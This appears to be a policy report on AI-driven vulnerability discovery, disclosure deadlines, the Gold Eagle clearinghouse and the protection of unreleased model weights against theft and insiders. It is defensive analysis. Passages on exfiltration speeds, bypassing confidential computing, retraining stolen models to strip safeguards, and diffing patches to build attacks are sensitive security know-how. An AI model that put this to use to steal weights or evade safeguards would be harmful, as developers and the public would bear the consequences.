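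Anthropic also has a backlog of unreported findings. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone on to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others. In October it started OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to maintainers who ask for them, without human review first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reported that penetration testers checked 97 of the scanner's serious findings. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was wrong. This accuracy is impressive, but the check covered an early version and only the most serious findings. The service speeds up reporting by leaving the checking to maintainers, so it suits projects that have already dealt with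 their verified reports.

Outside organisations using Anthropic's models have found many more flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* put the total at at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. The organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme that gave vetted defenders early access to Anthropic's best hacking model. In May, Anthropic let them share their findings more widely. Quartz (2026) reported that the change came amid pressure from lawmakers, including Representative Josh Gottheimer, who argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks.

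### The disclosure rules

A company that finds a flaw in someone else's software has to decide how long to keep it secret. From 2021, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave makers 90 days to release a patch. If they met the deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. For example, if a maker released a patch on day 47, the details came out on day 77.

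On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced this with a policy it calls "Full X". It now publishes the details X days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. X starts at 90, then falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team also dropped the 14-day grace period it offered makers who had nearly finished a patch. It can still publish early if the maker asks or someone else has already revealed the details. Flaws that attackers are already using fall under a separate Google policy, which has traditionally allowed seven days. Hardware flaws may get longer.

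Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gave Project Zero's reasons. Attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details for another month protects few people and may give users a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to argue with each maker about whether a flaw is really fixed.

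Since July 2025 Project Zero has also published a notice within a week of each report. It names the maker, the product and the deadline but gives no details of the flaw. Willis (2025) explained that companies that build on the software often take some time to pass a patch on to their own users. An early notice lets these companies know that a patch may be coming. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on makers but worried that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless alarm.

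By contrast, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit the company to a publication date, and OpenAI normally publishes only with the software maker's consent. A security engineer reviews each AI finding before OpenAI sends it. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software itself, so its own systems may be safer well before the public learns of the flaw. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI called this approach developer-friendly and argued that AI would find more complex flaws that take longer to fix.

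The exceptions are broad. OpenAI may publish a flaw without the maker's consent if attackers are using it, if the maker can't be reached or has not acted diligently, or if publication is essential to protect the public interest. It may also tell government agencies or other coordinating bodies instead of the maker. Makers therefore usually get plenty of time, but they can't predict how long OpenAI will wait before publishing.

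Since 2010, Microsoft has favoured coordinating disclosure with the software's maker without a fixed deadline. It reports flaws in other companies' products privately and normally waits for a patch before publishing details. If attacks begin before a patch is ready, it tries to agree with the maker on an early warning that includes steps users can take to protect themselves. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this practice, because it receives far more reports about its own software than most companies do and would benefit if everyone who found a flaw in Windows waited for a patch before publishing it.

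Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a default disclosure deadline of 90 days for flaws it reports before 1 January 2027. From that date, the default is 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and the default drops to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch is out, Anthropic usually waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, a kind of delay that Project Zero has just abandoned.

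Anthropic also promises not to send large numbers of findings to one project without first trying to agree a manageable pace. The deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*).

### The case for deadlines and the case against

A deadline gives a software maker a reason to fix a flaw that nobody else knows about. Without one, the maker can put off an embarrassing or expensive repair for years while users remain exposed. AI has strengthened the argument for deadlines, because people running similar models tend to find the same flaws. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reported 15 times as many duplicate submissions to its bounty programme as in 2023. Part of the rise must reflect a larger number of reports overall, and the submissions come from people who want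 a reward, not from criminals. But criminals can use similar tools, so the figure suggests that flaws stay secret for less time than they used to.

The argument against deadlines is that publishing an unpatched flaw reveals it to all attackers, including those who would never have found it. Microsoft made this complaint in January 2015, when Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before the patch was due, even though Microsoft had asked Google to wait. Waiting would have kept the flaw secret for two more days without delaying the patch. Google could reply that exceptions for large companies would soon make the deadline meaningless.

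When Project Zero consulted software makers about its new schedule, they said a strict deadline could push them to fix the flaws it reported first, even when someone else had reported worse ones. Some also warned that makers who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quoted the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expected software maintainers to "burn out and give up". In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys said the makers' objection to a sudden change was fair, but that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline".

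About two-thirds of the repairs that Project Zero lists for 2026 would have missed the 2028 deadline of 30 days. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) lists 57 reports from 2026 that makers had closed by 3 November. Nearly all were closed within 90 days, but only 36 within 60 days and 19 within 30. Some makers could probably go faster, because people tend to work to the deadline they have. The developers of FreeType, an open-source library that draws text, closed all four of their reports within four days.

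Six other reports had passed 90 days with no fix, and five of them concerned Google's own Pixel phones or Android. Three of the Pixel reports dated from March. Google can hardly lack the money or staff to fix them, which suggests that even a rich company finds some repairs slow or gives other work priority. Makers also have to handle the higher volume of reports. Project Zero sent Apple 22 in four days in late August, and ten weeks later Apple had closed eight of them.

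Monthly patching makes the 2028 deadline even harder to meet. Microsoft releases its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so releases are sometimes 35 days apart. If a report arrived just after one release, its deadline could pass before the next, and Microsoft would have to issue a special patch or let the details become public before the flaw was fixed. It can work quickly, though. In 2026, it fixed two Windows flaws reported by Project Zero, one in eight days and the other in 19.

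Anthropic has struggled to keep to its own deadline. In June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had passed 90 days without Anthropic publishing them, and that 168 more would do so within a month. In November, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for the future but gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that were already overdue. The extension was probably kind to maintainers and their users, but it also gives maintainers less reason to believe the new deadlines.

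Short deadlines seem right for large companies with paid security staff, who can hire more people or use AI to write patches. They are much harder to justify for volunteers who receive dozens of reports at once. For them, Anthropic's promise to agree a pace is more useful than any particular number of days. But pacing means that some confirmed flaws wait in Anthropic's queue. The deadline starts only when the finder sends the report, so until then nobody is fixing the flaw, and someone else with a similar model may find it.

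Anthropic does publish a record of these waiting findings without revealing what they are. For each one, it posts a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that they match. Outsiders can then check how long Anthropic held the flaw before reporting it. OpenAI and Microsoft could easily do the same.

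### One flaw under four policies

Suppose an AI agent finds a critical flaw in an open-source library for displaying images on 1 March 2027 (day 0), and the finder confirms and reports it the same day. The maintainers reply promptly and release a patch on day 40. The table shows when the public would learn of the flaw, depending on who found it.

| Finder | First public sign | Full details, with a patch on day 40 | If no patch ever comes |
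|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | By day 7, the product's name and the deadline only | Day 60 | Details on day 60 |
| Anthropic | Day 30, or day 40 with an extension | About day 70 | Disclosure on day 30, or day 44 with an extension |
| OpenAI | Day 40, with the patch | When the maintainers agree | No set day; OpenAI decides |
| Microsoft | Day 40, with the patch | Day 40 or later, by agreement | No set day; sooner if attacks begin |

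Anthropic's row is the least certain because it isn't clear how much the company would reveal on day 30. Its policy has one rule for sharing details "publicly with defenders" and another for publishing "full technical details". VulnCheck thought an earlier version of the policy contradicted itself. Without an extension, the maintainers would have to finish their patch during ten days in which attackers knew at least something about the flaw.

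Under Project Zero's policy, the date of disclosure also depends on when the flaw is reported. If it is reported in December 2026, the details would come out on day 90, 20 days later than under the old rule, which would have released them 30 days after the patch. The new policy is therefore more lenient until February for makers who patch quickly. If the flaw is reported in January 2028, the details would come out on day 30, before the patch.

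Day 40 may be the most important date for attackers under all four policies. The library is open source, so the patch is public, and an attacker with a good model can compare the old and new code and work out the flaw that day. Most users get the library inside a photo app or a web browser, so they are safe only after the app's maker adds the patched version and they install the update. If that takes a month, they are exposed from day 40 to day 70, and a disclosure policy can do little to prevent this.

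### Microsoft's early warnings and the SharePoint attacks

Microsoft tries to shorten this exposure for its own products by warning security companies before it releases a patch. Members of its Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in 2008, make antivirus software and intrusion detection tools. They sign a confidentiality agreement, and Microsoft then gives them technical details of coming patches, usually a day ahead and earlier for some trusted members. It has sometimes included a proof of concept. Members use this information to write detection rules, so their customers have some protection on the day the patch comes out, even if those customers haven't installed it yet.

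A member could leak the details before a patch exists. This has happened at least once. In 2012 Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese firm, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after details of a Windows flaw leaked. At least a dozen Chinese companies were members in 2025.

Chinese law adds to the worry. Since September 2021, companies that make software or network equipment in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The ministry shares these reports with other state bodies. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the reports reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The rules also forbid people to give unpublished details of a flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

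The 48-hour duty appears to apply to a maker's own products, so it does not clearly oblige a Chinese security firm to hand over what Microsoft tells it about Windows. But the state can apply pressure in other ways. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used open-source library, and reported it to the library's maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for not telling the government promptly. Some Chinese security firms also supply flaws to a database that the Ministry of State Security runs.

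These concerns became urgent in July 2025, when hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The victims included the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups it links to China. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the original flaws at a hacking contest in May and given Microsoft the details. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, which belongs to the programme, said Microsoft notified members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft later found that the first attempted attacks had also come on 7 July, the day before it released its patches.

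This timing is the main reason to suspect a leak, because the first attackers can't have learned of the flaws from patches that did not yet exist. However, they could have found the flaws independently, or learned of them from someone else who knew about the contest. The much larger wave of attacks from about 18 July could have happened without a leak, because Microsoft's first patches were incomplete and by then anyone could have studied them and found a way around them. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether information had leaked through the programme, but nobody has publicly proved that it did.

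Microsoft changed the programme without waiting for proof of a leak. In August 2025 it confirmed to Bloomberg that it had stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. These members now get a general written description when the public patch is released. This is a sensible precaution because a leak could harm every Microsoft customer, while the new limits mainly affect those members' customers, who may get detection rules later. The limits won't help much against attackers who can build an attack from the patch itself within hours.

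Reports under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act could leak too, but they concern flaws that attackers are already using, while a leak from the Chinese system could reveal flaws that no attacker yet knows about.

### The US clearinghouse

In June 2026 the United States took a different approach to collecting flaws, which relies on companies volunteering. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry, in consultation with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the national cyber director. As published in the Federal Register, the order requires the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning so that organisations don't all search the same code, to find and validate flaws, and to decide which patches are most urgent and help distribute them.

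The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, about two weeks after the order's 30-day deadline. It is in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CyberScoop reported that the White House said Gold Eagle was already receiving information about flaws and prioritising patches.

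The White House (2026) promised that its Gold Eagle clearinghouse would reduce duplicated scanning, but the government has been vague about who takes part. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials would describe the participants only as open-source partners and American critical infrastructure companies. SC Media (2026), in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, expected Anthropic to join. None of these sources shows how large a part OpenAI, Google or Microsoft plays.

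In August, CISA and the Treasury launched software that collects reports of flaws, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that pass go to VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used to connect people who find flaws with the software's makers. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* described the new software as an additional channel, which companies can use without giving up their own. Removing duplicates could help a small maintainer who would otherwise receive five reports of the same flaw. The software does little to relieve the shortage of people to write patches, and Gold Eagle has no authority to require fixes.

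Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown, though they thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. By late 2026 there was little public evidence either way. A count of flaws received, duplicates removed and patches released, like the one Anthropic keeps, would make Gold Eagle much easier to judge. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explained that companies deciding whether to join must also consider liability and confidentiality, because they may be giving the government details of weaknesses in their own products or their customers'.

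Gold Eagle's collection of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for spies, because someone who broke in could learn about many flaws at once, with the false alarms already removed. At the launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect the data, according to SC Media. CISA took two of its own systems offline in early 2024 after hackers got in through flaws in a commercial product.

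The government might also be tempted to use the flaws. The NSA, which helped to set up the clearinghouse, defends American systems but exploits software flaws to collect intelligence abroad. It kept one Windows flaw secret for years and told Microsoft only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. The order doesn't limit how long an agency may wait before telling the maker about a flaw, or what it may do with the flaw in the meantime.

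There is no public evidence that anyone has misused Gold Eagle. The risk is smaller while companies continue to report flaws directly to the software's makers, and it would grow if they usually reported through the clearinghouse instead. A rule requiring that makers be told of each flaw within a day or two, and barring the NSA from using it in operations, would remove much of the risk while still letting the clearinghouse do its job.

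## Protecting unreleased models from theft and insiders

A company can't recall a model's weights once someone has copied them. The copy works as well as the original, the thief can make more copies, and the company can't switch off a model running on someone else's computers.

In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of LLaMA, Meta's language model, on a public forum, about a week after Meta gave them to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

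A thief can also retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards. The damage has some limits, because the largest models need expensive hardware and a stolen one falls behind as better models appear. But a thief could do a lot of harm in a few months with a model that finds zero-days.

There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen an unreleased model's weights from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. This isn't very reassuring, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so a company might not notice the theft, or might not announce it. In early 2023 an intruder read messages on an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The public found out more than a year later, when the New York Times reported it.

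### The main protections

The simplest protection is to keep few copies. A popular model runs on many computers, each of which needs a copy of the weights. An unreleased model needs fewer copies, although researchers also save many versions during training. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops, but expected companies increasingly to confine them to data centres.

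Companies can also limit who has direct access to a model's weights. Most researchers don't need it, because they can work through an interface that passes questions to the model and returns its answers. The company can then give direct access to a handful of people, require a second person to approve each use, and log what they do.

Limits on outgoing data slow theft because model weights are so large. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill one terabyte. A thief could copy them in 80 seconds over a fast data-centre link of 100 gigabits a second. If the company capped outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights at one megabyte a second, copying would take more than 11 days, giving security staff time to notice. The cap need not disrupt research much, because a page of text is only a few kilobytes. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it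 was using limits of this kind. A thief could still compress the weights, take them slowly or carry them out on a disk.

Encryption makes a stolen disk useless without the key. But a computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the weights encrypted in memory and decrypting them only inside the processor. The company's systems release the key only after checking that the machine is running approved software. Even the machine's administrator should then be unable to read the weights, although attackers with physical access to the chips have sometimes bypassed these protections.

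Insiders are harder to stop because they need some access to do their jobs. Companies check backgrounds before hiring and watch for unusual behaviour, such as an employee opening files unrelated to their work. If two people must approve access, a thief has to recruit or deceive both. These measures slow research, so staff and managers will be tempted to make exceptions.

### RAND's five security levels

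*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for these protections. It defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop, and gives each attacker a rough budget for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
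| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | The ordinary operations of leading state hackers | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

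The steps between levels are uneven. An attacker at SL3 has a hundred times the budget of one at SL2 and may already work for the company. An attacker at the top level may also have techniques years ahead of anything publicly known.

Nevo and colleagues gave example measures for each level but did not intend them as a certification checklist. They considered SL5, the highest level, impossible at the time and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Even a system that meets SL5 only "could plausibly" stop the attackers that level is meant for. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for data centres at that level, appeared in 2026.

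AI companies do not publish which level they have reached, as the speaker in the *Security* talk acknowledged before giving an estimate. Outsiders therefore have to judge them mainly by what they promise.

### What the companies promise

These promises appear in frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer names dangerous abilities, explains how it tests for them, and bases its precautions on the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares the policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic.

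The table gives the main security promises in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

| Company and threshold | Operative words | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: the model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws | "security controls meeting High standard" | Partly, through audits and certificates |
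| OpenAI, Critical: it can build zero-day attacks on many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack, without help | "halt further development" until a Critical standard exists | Partly: releases are public, but training isn't |
| Google, cyber: the model gives enough help with major attacks to cause severe harm | "Security level 2+", or security Google otherwise judges "adequate" | No |
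| Google, AI research: the model substantially speeds up AI progress | Security level 3, with the same exception | No |
| Google, AI research: the model can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at similar cost | Security level 4, which "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole" | No |
| Microsoft, High: the model helps people with low to medium skill to carry out highly destructive attacks | "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | No, except by testing it with Microsoft's permission |
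| Microsoft, Critical: it helps low-skilled people to exploit major flaws, or experts to attack well-defended targets in new ways | "the highest level of security safeguards" | No, because Microsoft has not settled the measures |

OpenAI's High standard lists practices such as strict limits on access, approval of important changes by several people, and regular testing by simulated attackers. These are sensible, but most are not specific to AI, and OpenAI doesn't name a RAND level or say how capable a thief they should stop. It also promises to publish summaries of its security findings, repairs and main audit figures, which is the easiest of its promises to check. The Defense Factory figures partly fulfil that promise, although they came from OpenAI's own sprint and not from an independent audit.

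Google states its goals more precisely. Its level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for example through dedicated insider-risk teams and identity checks. Google DeepMind accepts that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that greatly helps with hacking. It still considers higher levels unjustified, because defenders could use AI to respond to a theft and stronger security would slow innovation. This trade-off is defensible, but defenders would have to find and patch flaws in their software before the thief exploited them. Judging by Anthropic's figures on patching open-source software, this would take far too long.

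The bigger weakness is the exception that lets Google apply less than the recommended level if its security matches what others apply to similar models. Google argues that thieves will take the worst-guarded model, so extra security at one company does society little good. That makes sense when several companies have equally capable models, but much less when one model is ahead of all the others. If every company used the same exception, the least careful one would set the standard for all. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the move to level 2+ but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

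Microsoft's security commitment for High-risk models roughly matches RAND's SL3, so on paper it is slightly stricter than Google's for models that can hack. Microsoft plans to encrypt the weights and to restrict access to those of its most capable models largely to core researchers and to safety and security teams. For Critical models, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave, but concedes that these practices need more work. It also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't reduce enough.

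Microsoft's framework covers models that Microsoft develops and outside models that it retrains using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Microsoft's ordinary cloud security therefore still protects an OpenAI model sold through Azure without such retraining, but the framework's extra promises don't apply to it.

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it made a stronger promise and later withdrew it. In May 2025 it began applying a security standard designed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. At the time, its policy required it to pause if it could not provide the safeguards a more dangerous model needed. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy without that requirement, arguing that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones might end up in the lead. It now separates what it will do alone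 from what it thinks the whole industry should do, much as Google does with level 4.

None of these companies clearly promises to protect a model with hacking abilities from a state determined to steal it. Not promising this may be honest, given RAND's view of SL5, but the commitments the companies do make offer little protection against the thieves who could do the most with the weights.

### OpenAI's promise to halt

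OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical threshold was first tested on 7 August 2026, when the company determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that threshold for cybersecurity. It stressed that this assessment was preliminary and that it had not classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI strengthened the encryption of model weights, restricted network access and paused Astra work that did not meet the new rules.

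On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. But some of Astra's training and testing met the stricter rules and continued. The delays were costly, so either the framework or the recent break-in at Hugging Face had some effect.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt starts and what counts as a Critical security standard. OpenAI could argue that the duty starts only when it formally classifies a model as Critical. However, in its separate 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. If it had applied the halt in the same way, it should have stopped developing Astra on 7 August unless it already had a Critical security standard. The stricter rules might count as one,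 but in its 18 August post OpenAI didn't describe them that way and instead announced that it would revise the framework.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The release is consistent with the promise only if OpenAI had specified a security standard for Critical models by then. The April 2025 framework contains security controls only for High models.

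OpenAI's leadership decides whether to go ahead. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations, but leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. A board committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outsiders would see none of this unless somebody published or leaked it.

### From pledges to law

Governments began by inviting promises about weights and have since made some of them enforceable.

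| Instrument | Who is covered | What companies must show about weights | Who enforces it, and the maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies, later joined by Apple | Nothing specific | Nobody; none | Historical |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | A public safety framework | Nobody; none | Historical, but the frameworks remain in use |
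| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and with revenue above $500 million | A published account of how they secure unreleased weights | State Attorney General; $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | A similar published account | State Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
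| EU Code of Practice, security chapter | Companies that sign; the AI Act also binds those that don't | A full framework for the AI Office, with a summary for the public where needed | AI Office, under the AI Act; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

In the White House commitments of July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others agreed to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs required it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. They did not have to report on what they did. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the pledge covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, and companies intended to follow it until regulations on the same issues took effect.

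At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies repeated the pledge on weights and promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Microsoft traces its framework to Seoul and published the first version in February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The commitments explain less about the other companies' frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023, as OpenAI (2025) noted when it reported its progress before the Paris summit, and Google published its first version a few days before Seoul.

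President Trump and six company leaders signed the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the six. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* noted.

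An outside auditor could fill the biggest gap in the earlier pledges, the lack of independent testing of companies' controls. But the accord's reported controls deal with what models can do and how they behave, so an auditor could follow the accord without examining how well a company guards its model weights. The accord also creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

California's SB 53 made the protection of unreleased models, the subject of the 2023 pledge, a legal duty. A developer must publish an account of how it guards against copying and unauthorised changes by insiders or outsiders. It must keep the promises in that account and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it complies. It can leave out details to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five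 years.

The law sets no minimum level of security. It also gives companies a reason to make vague commitments, because a company that promises only "appropriate" controls is much harder to sue than one that promises to stop a cybercrime group.

OpenAI has dealt with this by keeping two documents. It designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law. The *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, and it contains the promise to halt at Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the same level of hacking ability in almost the same words, as "Tier 3", but doesn't tie a halt to it. There, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, so development could continue. California could still argue that the two documents belong together, since OpenAI describes them as jointly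 setting out its practices. On the more natural reading, though, OpenAI's most demanding security promise is probably not enforceable under SB 53.

The legal document is broader in other ways. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document follows California's definition, which sets the threshold at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The document's security measures also apply to every model the laws cover, without waiting for a test result. They include encrypting weights in storage and in transit, requiring several people to approve access, and blocking outgoing connections by default when a model runs.

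New York's RAISE Act will require little more of a company that already complies with California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it close to the California law. The main additions are a higher penalty for repeated violations and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office could matter more than the penalty if it hires people who can judge the quality of a security plan.

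Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to more. Signing is a voluntary way to show that a company meets the AI Act's requirement to protect its most advanced models adequately. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the AI Office in some other way. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

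The Code's security chapter requires a signer to set a goal that names the attackers it aims to stop, including insiders and outside criminals. The signer must then adopt protections that meet the goal, such as a register of every place where the weights are stored. The duty ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The Code doesn't require a particular RAND level, but a company must justify its choice of attackers to a regulator that can read the full framework. OpenAI's public document lists measures against insiders but doesn't name the outside attackers the company aims to stop, so the public can't tell how ambitious its goal is. The AI Office can ask for this information, as it began doing in August.

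The laws have clearly changed what companies write, but it is harder to tell whether they have made any model more difficult to steal. The security headings in OpenAI's document, such as hardening access to unreleased model parameters, closely match those in the Code. In its list of changes for February 2026, Microsoft attributes a revision of its framework to the Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but none of the specific changes it lists concerns the security of weights.

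### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most detailed attempt to check the 2023 pledges. It scores 16 companies against a rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit for what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

Scores for protecting weights were much lower, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero because they explained nothing about their protections. The other five must have averaged about 54%, so they explained theirs fairly well on average.

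These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its weights well but never said so would get zero, as would one that protected them poorly. Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep some details of their weight security from thieves, and less reason for secrecy about most of the other commitments, so a low average for weights was to be expected.

But a score of zero is hard to excuse completely. A company could name the attackers it aims to stop, or report that an outside firm had tried and failed to steal the weights, without helping a thief much. The study recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a way others can verify. SB 53 now requires companies to disclose this but does not require verification.

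Later ratings also rely mostly on public documents. In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the researchers calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on each criterion would score 52%. The Future of Life Institute's safety index that month gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Neither assessment tested whether anyone could steal a model, and both came before the 2026 versions of the frameworks.

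### The insider problem

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room. According to the allegations described in AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the company found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Existing cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about half a dozen times that month, although the engineer had no authority to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera inside, which allegedly filmed the engineer checking behind the television.

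According to the complaint, the engineer had also used a workplace software tool to ask repeatedly about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and had left a bag containing another recording device in a different room. It is unclear from the complaint what the engineer meant to do with any recordings. OpenAI fired the engineer and reported no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

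If the allegations are true, OpenAI responded well once it had found the device. It used its own models to help trace the device to an employee, and the arrest came nine days after the discovery. The case is less encouraging about prevention, because the alleged visits and the searches for meeting rooms might have looked suspicious together, but there is no indication that anyone connected them before the device was found.

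In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software in the company's AI data centres. The engineer had copied material from Google's files into a note-taking app on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This went on for about a year before Google discovered it. This simple method worked because the engineer was allowed to read much of the material.

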